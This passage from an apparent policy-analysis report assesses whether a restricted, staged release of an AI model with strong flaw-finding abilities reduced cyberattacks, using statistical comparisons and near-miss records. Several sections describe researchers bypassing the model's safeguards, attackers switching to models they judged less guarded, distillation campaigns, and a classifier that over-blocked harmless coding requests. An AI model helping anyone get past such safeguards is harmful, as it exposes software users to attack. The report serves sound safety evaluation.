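He also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with reporting at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. For a typical researcher in this group, that drop was about one flaw every two years. The group also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code, and was no more likely to stop reporting flaws.

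Mosk's explanation is that the firms' own AI-assisted searches left less for these researchers to find. If so, outsiders would have reported some of the flaws that the firms found with the model anyway, and the head start only meant that those flaws were found sooner. The researchers' move would also spread some of the benefit to firms without access. The 120 per cent is therefore slightly too low, because flaws found in the comparison firms' code reduce the measured difference.

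The move may have other causes. Because so many reports had arrived by March, Google cut its payments for Chrome bugs in spring 2026 and changed the rules to favour reports that add to what it finds itself. This gave Chrome specialists a reason to look for bugs elsewhere, whether or not Google had Mythos Preview. The specialists' lead in Glasswing code had also been shrinking during 2025, so part of the fall may be a continuation of that trend.

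### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

After the launch, attackers exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing firms' published flaws. Mosk dated attacks using the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues, and checked each flaw for evidence of exploitation over the same number of days. The table shows how far the share fell relative to its level before the launch. An asterisk marks a fall statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

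| Exploited | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within one month of publication | −65%* | −37% |
| Within three months of publication | −45% | −66%* |
| By the day of publication (zero-days) | −71%* | −61%* |

Compared with Chinese firms, the one-month result is a fall of 0.9 percentage points from 1.4 per cent. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", because only 13 firms had access and few flaws were exploited. In the three-month comparison, eight of the Chinese firms' flaws were exploited, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'. The first evidence of attacks on Chinese products also typically appears 175 days after a flaw is published, whereas for Glasswing firms it typically appears by the day of publication.

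Even a well-established fall in the share would not prove that there were fewer attacks. Like VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published flaws, the share is diluted when firms publish more flaws that attackers ignore. If disclosures triple and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the share falls by two thirds.

Pre-emption would be a real benefit. A firm pre-empts an attack when it finds and fixes a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have found and used. If firms do this often enough, the number of exploited flaws falls, and zero-days should fall the most because they are the flaws that attackers find first.

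The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk could estimate the change only against the 26 large firms, because attacks on Chinese products were too rare. This finding is weak because the estimate covers only flaws published in the first two months after the launch. Its margin of error allows anything from a 68 per cent fall in exploited flaws to a 38 per cent rise. For zero-days, the range is from a 73 per cent fall to an 84 per cent rise.

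Mosk attributes the lower share of zero-days to dilution and adds that scanning lowers it almost automatically. Firms often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack that uses it, but the flaws they find by reading code are usually not known to be in use. If they publish a thousand such flaws, the zero-day share drops regardless of how many zero-days attackers have.

Mosk does find what he calls the premise of pre-emption, that attackers were not using the additional flaws. The flaws still looked risky. Their EPSS scores, which forecast exploitation, were about as high as those of earlier flaws, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Firms reached these flaws first, but Mosk's data do not show how many of them attackers would have rediscovered. In the abstract, Mosk credits AI with helping defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them", which is easy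 to read as a claim about averted attacks, but his evidence does not establish that.

It is also too early to know what attackers do with the published flaws. Only five of the Glasswing firms' flaws from the launch period were first exploited in the 90 days after publication, too few for Mosk to analyse the timing. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers attributed the growth in exploited flaws up to August to attackers quickly weaponising high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. If the same happens with the Glasswing firms' products, the additional disclosures could harm users who are slow to update.

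### Could six months reveal fewer zero-days?

The Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month between them, so investigators would expect 24 in six months if access made no difference. By chance alone, the number could easily be 19 or 29. To conclude with the usual confidence that the rate has fallen, they would need to see 15 or fewer, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time at the old rate. The table shows how often they would see 15 or fewer if the rate had fallen, assuming that zero-days occur independently.

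| True fall in zero-days | Expected in six months | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25% | 18 | 29% |
| 33% | 16 | 47% |
| 50% | 12 | 84% |

Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, and a six-month study would have that chance only if zero-days fell by about half or more. Even if Glasswing had prevented a quarter of all zero-days, the study would probably have missed it. Detecting a fall of that size reliably would take nearly two years. Mosk's estimate covers two months, in which one would expect eight zero-days, so only a fall of about 70 per cent or more could be detected reliably.

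Even this is optimistic, because it treats the old rate as known exactly and ignores the comparison firms. The 26 large firms had about 33 zero-days in the 27 months before the launch, or roughly seven every six months. Such a small number varies a lot by chance, which makes the comparison less precise. By a rough calculation that allows for this, the rate would have to fall by around three quarters.

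Any effect on zero-days should also take time to appear. Mosk points out that the zero-days attackers used between April and September were largely developed before Glasswing began. To pre-empt those attacks, a firm would have had to find the same flaws that attackers already knew about.

Several partners discover attacks as well as suffer them, which further complicates the comparison. Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all have teams that look for break-ins. If Mythos Preview made those teams better at spotting attacks, the number of recorded zero-days could stay level while the true number fell. If the firms moved staff from watching for attacks to repairing code, the recorded number could fall even if the true number did not. Mosk got similar results using only CISA's catalogue, which depends less on any one company but still contains only attacks that somebody noticed.

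### Why the study cannot measure attacker delay

Because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from attackers, they could not use it against Microsoft, which had early access, or Huawei, which did not. Any protection this gave applied to both groups of firms, so comparing the groups cannot detect it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted release would have led to 40 attacks on the Glasswing firms and 10 on the Chinese firms, and that the restriction halved both, preventing 25 attacks. Difference-in-differences would show no effect, because attacks on both groups would have fallen in the same proportion. It would also show no effect if the restriction had stopped no attacks. Mosk's results are therefore evidence about the defender head start but not about attacker delay.

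These comparisons also tell us less about the head start than they may seem to. They use the firms without access to estimate what would have happened to Microsoft or Google without the model. That matches a scenario in which Anthropic released the model to nobody, rather than an immediate public release, which would have given it to Microsoft and Google too.

The value of finding flaws first should become easier to see now that attackers have comparable models. GLM-5.3's weights became available at the end of August. If the Glasswing firms removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, attacks on their products should have risen less since then than attacks on firms without access. But many of the large non-Chinese firms may have joined Glasswing in June, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that from 21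 August any company with an enterprise subscription could have Mythos 5 scan its code. That leaves mainly the Chinese firms for comparison. Attacks on their products typically go undetected for 175 days, so useful results are unlikely before the spring of 2027.

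## Can synthetic controls or before-and-after data show what would have happened?

Mosk's comparison depends on Chinese firms, which are poor stand-ins for Microsoft or Google. Researchers can try to build a better stand-in by combining several comparison units into a synthetic control. Or they can use an interrupted time series, which uses the affected unit's own past to predict what would have happened next. Both methods have produced convincing results on other subjects. For staged releases, a synthetic control could at best measure the defender head start, and before-and-after data have so far shown large changes but not what caused them.

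### How a synthetic control works

In 1988 California's voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales then fell, but they had already been falling faster in California than in the rest of the country. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without the law. It used a weighted average of sales in five other states: Utah (33.4 per cent), Nevada (23.4 per cent), Montana (19.9 per cent), Colorado (16.4 per cent) and Connecticut (6.9 per cent).

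They chose these weights so that the mix matched California before the law, both in cigarette sales and in things that predict smoking, such as the price of a pack. In 1988 Californians bought 90.1 packs each. The figure for the mix was 91.6, whereas the average of the 38 available states was 114.2. In general, if unit 1 is affected and the others are not, the calculation for each period *t* after the intervention is:

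synthetic outcome(*t*) = *w*₂*Y*₂(*t*) + *w*₃*Y*₃(*t*) + …, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one

effect(*t*) = *Y*₁(*t*) − synthetic outcome(*t*)

The restrictions on the weights keep the mix within the range of real data. Without them, a researcher could fit California's past with something like three times Utah minus twice Nevada, which doesn't describe any plausible place. The weights also depend only on data from before the intervention, so researchers can set them before seeing any results, which prevents them from picking the comparison that gives the answer they want.

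By 2000, sales in California were 26 packs per person below those of the synthetic California. From 1989 to 2000, the gap averaged almost 20 packs, or about 25 per cent.

To check whether chance could explain this, Abadie and colleagues ran placebo tests. They applied the same method to each of the 38 other states, as if that state had passed such a law in 1988. For 19 of these states, the method reproduced earlier sales almost as well as it did for California, and none of the 19 had as large a fall afterwards. If the law had no effect and each of the 20 states, including California, was equally likely to have the largest fall, the chance of it being California would be one in 20.

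A study with few comparison units cannot produce a low p-value (the probability of so extreme a result by chance). With *J* comparison units, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*J* + 1). Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 units, since 18 give 1/19, or 0.053. Even with 19, the affected unit has to rank first, because ranking second gives 0.10. Abadie and colleagues got a lower p-value, 1/39 or 0.026, from a test that compares each state's gap after 1988 with its gap before. That test let them keep all 38 states, including those the method fitted badly.

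### An example with three ecosystems

Suppose the maintainers of software ecosystem A, such as the shared packages of one programming language, get access to a restricted model at the start of the fourth quarter, while the maintainers of ecosystems B and C do not. The table shows invented counts of the flaws that attackers exploit in each ecosystem each quarter.

| Quarter | A | B | C | Synthetic A (0.6 B + 0.4 C) | Gap |
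|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 (A has access) | 21 | 25 | 30 | 27 | −6 |
| 5 (A has access) | 20 | 30 | 25 | 28 | −8 |

A before-and-after comparison suggests that access did harm, because A's average rose from 17 exploited flaws a quarter to 20.5. The synthetic control suggests that access prevented 14 flaws from being exploited, because attacks on the other two ecosystems grew much faster. But with only two comparison ecosystems, the p-value can't fall below one third, so this would be weak evidence however well the synthetic control fitted A's data from before access.

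The estimate of 14 also assumes that A's access didn't affect B or C. If B shares code with A, A's patches may also protect B, which makes A's head start look less useful than it was. Suppose the patches protected B from five exploited flaws a quarter. Without A's access, B would have had 30 exploited flaws and then 35. The synthetic figures would have been 30 and 31, and the true benefit to A would be 20 averted exploits instead of 14.

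Attackers who move to softer targets have the opposite effect. Suppose B was unaffected, but attackers who found A harder turned to C and exploited five more flaws there each quarter. Without A's access, C would have had 25 and 20 exploits, and the synthetic figures would have been 25 and 26. Access averted ten exploits in A and caused ten in C, so it had no overall benefit, but the synthetic control estimate is still 14 averted.

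Abadie and colleagues considered similar problems. Anti-smoking sentiment could have spread from California to other states, and tobacco companies could have moved advertising money out of those states to fight for the Californian market. Either would have reduced smoking in the comparison states and made California's law look less effective. They judged these effects to be small. Nobody can assume such effects are small for software, because the same libraries run in thousands of products and attackers can change targets in minutes.

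### Which units could serve?

Software vendors are the obvious candidates for measuring a head start. The 26 large non-Chinese firms in Mosk's second comparison are enough for a placebo test, with a lowest possible p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. But they can serve as controls only through May 2026, because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. For similar reasons, Abadie and colleagues dropped four states that had started their own tobacco programmes and seven that had sharply raised cigarette taxes, and they ended their study in 2000 because such measures were spreading across the country. They still had 12 years of results, compared with two months for Glasswing.

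A weighted average of other firms also can't match Microsoft or Google if they publish more flaws than any comparison firm. Similarly, no weighted average of other states could match New Hampshire, which sold more cigarettes per person than any other state in the sample. Researchers could match growth rather than totals by dividing each firm's monthly count by its own average for 2025. That makes firms of different sizes comparable, but small vendors' figures would be erratic, since going from one flaw to three triples the figure.

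A synthetic control also would not remove the main doubt about Mosk's result, which is that the Glasswing firms may have adopted other AI tools faster than the rest. Difference-in-differences can correct for hidden differences between firms only if the effect of those differences stays constant. A synthetic control can also handle differences whose effect changes over time, but only if they had already affected the data used for matching. Google's own AI system for searching Chrome's code dates from early 2026, so a mix of firms chosen to match Google's disclosures in 2024 and 2025 would not account for it.

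Individual products might be easier to match than whole companies, but comparable products are often affected too. For example, no major browser is left to serve as a comparison. Google, Apple and Microsoft were all launch partners. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also worked with Anthropic. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148 and another 271 fixed in Firefox 150. Many smaller browsers are built on Chrome's code and inherit its patches.

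Whole ecosystems, such as WordPress plugins or the packages of one programming language, have enough exploited flaws to show a trend. But finding 19 that are large, similar and untouched would be hard, especially since Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects by November.

For vendors, the small number of attacks may be the worst problem. The 13 Glasswing firms publish about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploit within three months, or half a flaw per firm per month. Each firm's monthly history is therefore mostly zeros and ones, and weights chosen to reproduce it mostly fit chance variation. Abadie and colleagues show that the method's bias becomes small when the record before the intervention is long compared with the size of random fluctuations. The record may be long enough for monthly disclosures, but it isn't for attacks on a single firm.

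A synthetic control can't measure how much the staged release delayed attackers, for the same reason as in Mosk's study. Anthropic withheld the model from attackers everywhere, so any weighted combination of units would also be affected by the withholding.

Comparing types of attack could get round this problem, but it is hard to find a type that AI doesn't affect. If the restricted model would have helped attackers exploit flaws but not guess passwords, trends in password attacks could stand in for what would have happened anyway. However, the agents that attacked East Asian universities in September tried passwords as well as searching for flaws. On the defenders' side, Mosk separated memory-safety flaws, such as writing past the end of a buffer, from other flaws. AI finds memory-safety flaws most easily because they make a program crash. The Glasswing firms' disclosures of these flaws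 rose by about 90 per cent relative to Chinese firms, but their disclosures of all other flaws rose by about 115 per cent, so comparing the two types would have suggested that the model had no effect.

### Synthetic controls of AI releases

No published synthetic control appears to measure how an AI release, staged or not, affected harm. Those that study AI mostly measure productivity. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares Microsoft engineers who were using AI coding agents in one week of January 2026 with colleagues who never used them, divided at random into ten groups. It measures the number of code changes accepted per engineer per day, over 461 days before that week and 115 days from its start. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) uses synthetic controls to estimate the effect of the coding assistant GitHub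 Copilot on open-source projects. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) combines synthetic controls with difference-in-differences to study coding activity on GitHub.

Unlike a study of harm, these studies have daily code submissions, an exact date for each submission, and some programmers without the tool to compare with those who have it.

The closest thing to a study of a restriction comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for most of April 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Compared with a synthetic control built from other countries' data, Italy's use of tools for bypassing internet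 blocks rose. This is evidence of how quickly people evade a restriction when the product is still available in neighbouring countries, but not of whether the restriction made anyone safer.

### A jump after ChatGPT's launch

Researchers without comparison units can extend the affected series' earlier trend and measure how far later data depart from it. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this for the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public all at once, so a sound estimate of its effect on crime would be useful evidence about the harm that follows an unrestricted release.

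Their first dataset comes from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report internet addresses that have attacked them or sent spam. It contains 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. The second contains 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from the website Chainabuse, starting in January 2021. For each, they fitted this equation to the weekly counts:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × launch + β₃ × time since launch + error

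The variable "launch" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the weekly trend before the release, β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier trend, per week (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at launch (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in trend, per week (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |
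| p-value of the change in trend | 0.079 | 0.044 |

Malicious addresses jumped to about 24 per cent above the roughly 4.6 million a week that the earlier trend predicts, and the jump is very unlikely to be due to chance. The later change in trend is not statistically significant for malicious addresses. For scams, the change in trend is just significant in the table, but it is no longer significant (p = 0.263) once Luu and Samuel adjust for correlation between neighbouring weeks and for the price of Bitcoin.

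The later decline in malicious addresses, 16,670 a week, adds up to about 800,000 over the 48 weeks from the launch to the end of the data. That would leave only 0.3 million of the original jump of 1.12 million. Luu and Samuel call the decline "trivial" because they compare a single week's decline with the whole jump. The estimate is so uncertain that the data can't show whether the effect lasted or had mostly disappeared within a year.

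The larger problem is that the equation counts any change around the end of November 2022 as an effect of ChatGPT. The data on addresses start in January 2022, so the period before the launch contains no December, and the equation can't separate ChatGPT's effect from an ordinary rise in attacks around Christmas. More administrators may have started sending reports to AbuseIPDB, perhaps automatically, which would raise the count without any new attacks. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, 19 days before the launch, leaving many worried customers for scammers to target. The jump is also suspiciously large. To cause it, criminals would have had to start using ChatGPT on an enormous scale almost at once, even though any developer had been able to use OpenAI's GPT-3 to write convincing emails for about a year.

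A control series would help with some of these problems. If reports of attacks that need no writing or programming had also jumped, ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause. Luu and Samuel say a control series would strengthen the method, but they did not use one. They could also have tried false launch dates, as Mosk did, to see how often the equation produces a jump when nothing happened. Their checks changed only the statistical model and kept the same date. They warn that "causality must be interpreted with caution", and their jump of 1.12 million is very weak evidence about an unrestricted release.

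### Forecasts as a comparison

A forecast published before an intervention has an advantage over a trend fitted afterwards, because nobody can adjust it to suit the result. On 11 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published a forecast of the year's CVE count. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports a median of 59,427 and a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673.

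Gamblin compared the forecast with the first four months of the year and found 20,293 CVEs where he expected 13,873, an excess of 46 per cent. The excess is hard to attribute to AI, because January was already 28 per cent over the forecast and Glasswing's partners did not have the model before about March. Most of the excess came from two organisations that issue identifiers. GitHub issued 3,528 more than in the same months of 2025, largely because it was assigning them to old advisories that lacked them, and VulnCheck issued 811 more.

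The excess also depends on the forecast used. Gamblin gives FIRST's forecast total for the year as 43,757, well below the published median. Spreading the published median over the year in the same way gives about 18,800 CVEs by the end of April and reduces the excess to 8 per cent.

Gamblin then made a new forecast from data up to 30 April that accounted for the growth at GitHub and VulnCheck. It predicted 33,604 CVEs from May to October. Mosk's totals imply that about 67,500 appeared between the start of May and 28 October, twice the forecast. So something changed after April, and its effect was much larger than the growth earlier in the year. But Glasswing expanded in June, public models improved throughout the period, and outside researchers sent in far more reports. The forecast can't show how many of the extra 34,000 CVEs came from each of these causes.

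FIRST's interval is too wide to reveal even a change of this size. Mosk's totals show about 87,800 CVEs in 2026 by 28 October. At the pace of the previous six months, the year would end near 112,000, still inside the range FIRST considered likely in February.

Epoch AI looked only at high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 well-known organisations, which leaves out most of the growth at GitHub and VulnCheck. These organisations published about 1,550 such flaws in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. July's total was roughly five times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview was announced, which was about 490. Comparing against a past record is cruder than comparing against a forecast because it doesn't account for growth already under way, but no plausible trend would have led from 490 to 2,500 within a few months.

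The cause is unclear. Epoch AI's group includes both Glasswing partners and firms such as Oracle, whose switch to monthly patches may have brought some disclosures forward. Epoch AI adds that people may have found more flaws partly because more of them were looking. It also raised the old record from 440 to 490 when severity ratings changed, and the 2026 figures may change in the same way. Above all, these series count what defenders published, so estimating averted harm would require a forecast of attacks, which would face the same objections.

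### The June 2026 suspension

When a treatment can be switched off and on again, researchers can check whether an effect disappears and returns with it, which rarely happens by coincidence. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed the US government's order of 12 June 2026, seems to offer such a test. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's statements.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
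|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Off | Off |
| 26–30 June | Off | Returning to selected US organisations |
| From 1 July | Public, with a stricter classifier | Selected US organisations, with others to follow |

The suspension lasted about 19 days for Fable 5 and two weeks for the first users of Mythos 5, far too short to visibly affect attack records. At its rate in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck would add about 52 newly exploited flaws to its catalogue in 19 days. Chance alone could easily make that number 38 or 66, so a fall of less than about a quarter would go unnoticed even if every attack were discovered immediately.

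Attacks are often discovered months after they begin. If an attacker failed to build an exploit on 20 June because Fable 5 was off, the resulting drop in recorded attacks might appear in September, long after the model had returned. An attacker could also have waited until July, losing only time. Attacks recorded during the suspension often began before either model existed.

Even a much longer suspension would have been a poor test, because both models had been available for only three days and there was no settled period of use to compare it with. Glasswing's expansion ten days before the order also probably affected June's disclosures more than the suspension did.

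Attackers lost little when Fable 5 went offline, because its safeguards already blocked most of what they would have wanted. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed those safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and these models all stayed available. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the capability tests of GPT-5.5 also make it plausible. Glasswing partners presumably kept Mythos Preview too, since Anthropic said the order affected none of its other models.

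Anthropic had also trained a new classifier for the model's return. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Any change after 1 July could be due to the classifier instead of the model's return.

US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones, which might have provided a comparison. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access, but that it was unclear which. Without their names, outsiders can't compare the two groups. Anthropic could, at least for outcomes that change within days, such as the number of flaws each partner found.

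Even a clear result from the suspension would only have compared a protected release of the two newest models with no release of them. Attackers never had Mythos 5 without safeguards in June, so data from that month can't show what the restriction on it prevented.

### Where before-and-after data worked

Before-and-after comparisons can be convincing when harm is frequent and shows up quickly. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied police action against booters, websites that charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. It used five years of attack records, mostly from sensors that detect a common form of flooding. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied a 1995 US crackdown on companies that supplied methamphetamine ingredients. The authorities closed two suppliers that may have provided more than half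 of the ingredients used nationally.

| Intervention | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its market for booters, 2016 | Fewer attacks worldwide | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizes booter websites and makes arrests, December 2018 | Attacks fall by about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| US closes suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Price triples | Back to normal within 4 months |
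| Same closures | Purity falls from 90 to 20 per cent, related hospital admissions by half | Close to earlier levels within 18 months |

Collier and colleagues could also compare several interventions, whereas Luu and Samuel had only one date. Taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Collier and colleagues also had a comparison country for one intervention, which Luu and Samuel did not. While Britain's National Crime Agency ran online adverts warning young people that booters are illegal, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks on American targets kept rising.

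These interventions took away something people were already using, so use could fall from a high level. A staged release withholds something attackers have never had, so attacks won't drop when it begins. Researchers can instead look for a rise in attacks when attackers get an equivalent. For Mythos Preview, the best dates to test are the releases of GLM-5.3's weights in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November. If exploited flaws increased after both dates, coincidence would be a less likely explanation than if they increased after only one. Researchers would still have no comparison country, because anyone in the world could download the weights. Attacks are also discovered slowly, which would make the timing of any increase less clear.

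In both studies, the effects faded as people found other suppliers, and the effect on methamphetamine prices faded within months. Open-weight equivalents of Mythos Preview arrived in about the same time. A restriction that works may therefore have an effect for only a few months, which a comparison of yearly totals could easily miss.

Dobkin and Nicosia's results also show the danger of measuring an intermediate outcome instead of the final harm. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, but they found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Someone who had looked only at price, purity and drug use would have concluded that the crackdown reduced crime.

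## What can near misses and blocked attempts add?

Serious attacks are too rare, and come to light too slowly, to reveal much about a staged release. Near misses are more common. These are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or because someone intervened. Four kinds of record could provide some evidence about a restricted model.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
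| Refused requests | Somebody asked for dangerous help and a safeguard blocked it |
| Accounts closed during an operation | Which models real attackers use, and for what |
| Unauthorised access to the restricted model | How well the restriction keeps people out, and what they do if they get in |
| Accidents by the model itself | What damage the model can do without any attacker |

None of these records shows how many attacks were averted. To estimate that number, investigators need to know how likely each event was to end in harm. Nuclear regulators have been estimating such probabilities since 1979.

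### How nuclear regulators score near misses

Operators of US nuclear reactors must report certain failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff screen every report for precursors, which are events that brought a reactor closer to core damage (the fuel overheats and may melt). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. If an event such as a loss of grid power required the safety systems to respond, staff calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any accompanying equipment failures. If equipment was out of order but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

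Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear plant's backup generator is broken for 90 days. The chance of losing grid power in that time is 1 per cent. If the plant lost grid power, the chance of core damage would be 0.05 per cent without the generator and 0.005 per cent with it.

increase in probability = 0.01 × (0.0005 − 0.00005) = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶

The NRC counts such a fault as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), so this one qualifies. An increase of one in 10,000 makes it an "important" precursor, and one in 1,000 makes it a "significant" one. NRC records for 2024 include several real generator failures with increases between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. One left a generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania inoperable for 96 days.

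An older NRC annual report counted 138 precursors in a decade, enough to test whether their frequency was changing. The last significant one dated from 2002. The absence of meltdowns is much less informative. If about 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage, the rule of three implies only that the yearly rate of core damage is below roughly one in 330 per reactor.

The method works because the NRC has a model of each plant and long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Attackers, unlike equipment, look for another way in when they are blocked, and nobody has comparable failure rates for them.

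### The same sum for a restricted model

For a staged release, the equivalent calculation adds up the difference the restriction made to each event:

averted harm = Σ (*p*ᵢ(alternative) − *p*ᵢ(restriction)) × *L*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that event *i* ends in harm under each release decision, and *L*ᵢ is the loss if it does. Suppose a developer records three near misses in a year. The losses and probabilities below are invented, and the low and high columns show how far two reasonable analysts might disagree.

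| Event | Loss | Reduction in probability, low–high | Averted harm, low–high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A criminal applies for the restricted model and is turned away | $50 million | 0.1–10 points | $0.05–5 million |
| The developer cuts off a stolen login after two hours | $20 million | 0.5–20 points | $0.1–4 million |
| A group seeking to attack a power grid fails to get access | $10 billion | 0.001–1 point | $0.1–100 million |
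| Total | | | $0.25–109 million |

The high total is more than 400 times the low one, although both analysts agree on what happened and how much each attack would have cost. If every loss were twice their estimate, the totals would only double. Nearly all the disagreement is about the grid attack, for which the analysts have to choose between tiny probabilities that no data can distinguish.

The estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the criminal in the first row moves to an open-weight model that no company monitors, the chance of a successful attack might rise from 2 to 3 per cent. The restriction would then have caused an expected loss of $0.5 million, making the low total negative.

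A logged event adds nothing to the sum if the public model would have refused the same request, because the restriction then made no difference. But people who never tried to get the model because they knew they couldn't leave no record, so the sum may miss much of a restriction's effect.

### Refused requests

Refusals should be the most common of these records, but they are hard to interpret. One person who rephrases a request 50 times can produce 50 refusals. A stricter filter also produces more refusals from the same users. In July, for example, Anthropic's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests. Defenders get refusals too, as Hugging Face's staff did while responding to a break-in that month.

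A log may show no refusals because it was switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Claude models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the log would have shown no attempts for eleven months.

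Anthropic later had a Claude model search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is about the closest biology has come to testing what happens without a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the safeguard is unnecessary. By the rule of three, finding no misuser among 50,000 people is compatible with a true rate as high as six in 100,000, or 6,000 people among 100 million users, even if the search would have caught every misuser. Contractors who sign up to rate chatbot answers are also not a random sample of the public, let alone of would-be terrorists, though Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got such a job.

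### Operations that Anthropic shut down

Accounts closed during an operation at least belong to people who were trying to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used the public Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one misuse case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival.

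A working restriction would explain that, but there are other possible explanations. Fable 5 was public for only about 65 of the 274 days covered, and investigators need time to notice an operation. Anthropic also picked the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". To compare misuse of Opus with misuse of Fable, we would need to know how many people tried to misuse each model and how many of them Anthropic caught.

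Attackers may also have moved to other models. Anthropic observed one such case. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills while preparing GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much that Z.ai gave up, and its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Fable's safeguards may have slowed Z.ai or lowered the quality of its work, but they did not keep it from building a substitute.

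A Russian-speaking criminal group came closer to the kind of blocked attempt that a staged release should produce. The group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. So at least one attacker wanted more than the public models offered, which is the first condition for attacker delay. What the group would have done with the model is unknown, and it kept attacking other targets with stolen access to models that were already available.

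Other cases show how much attackers could do without a restricted model. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search the software of network appliances around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The baseline should include these findings, because if such a group could get them from public models, withholding Mythos Preview would have prevented less harm than its test scores suggest.

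Many of the operations weren't near misses. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Closing an account after such a theft may prevent another, but the theft itself still counts as harm. Closing accounts may also stop an operation only briefly. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

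### People who got into Mythos Preview

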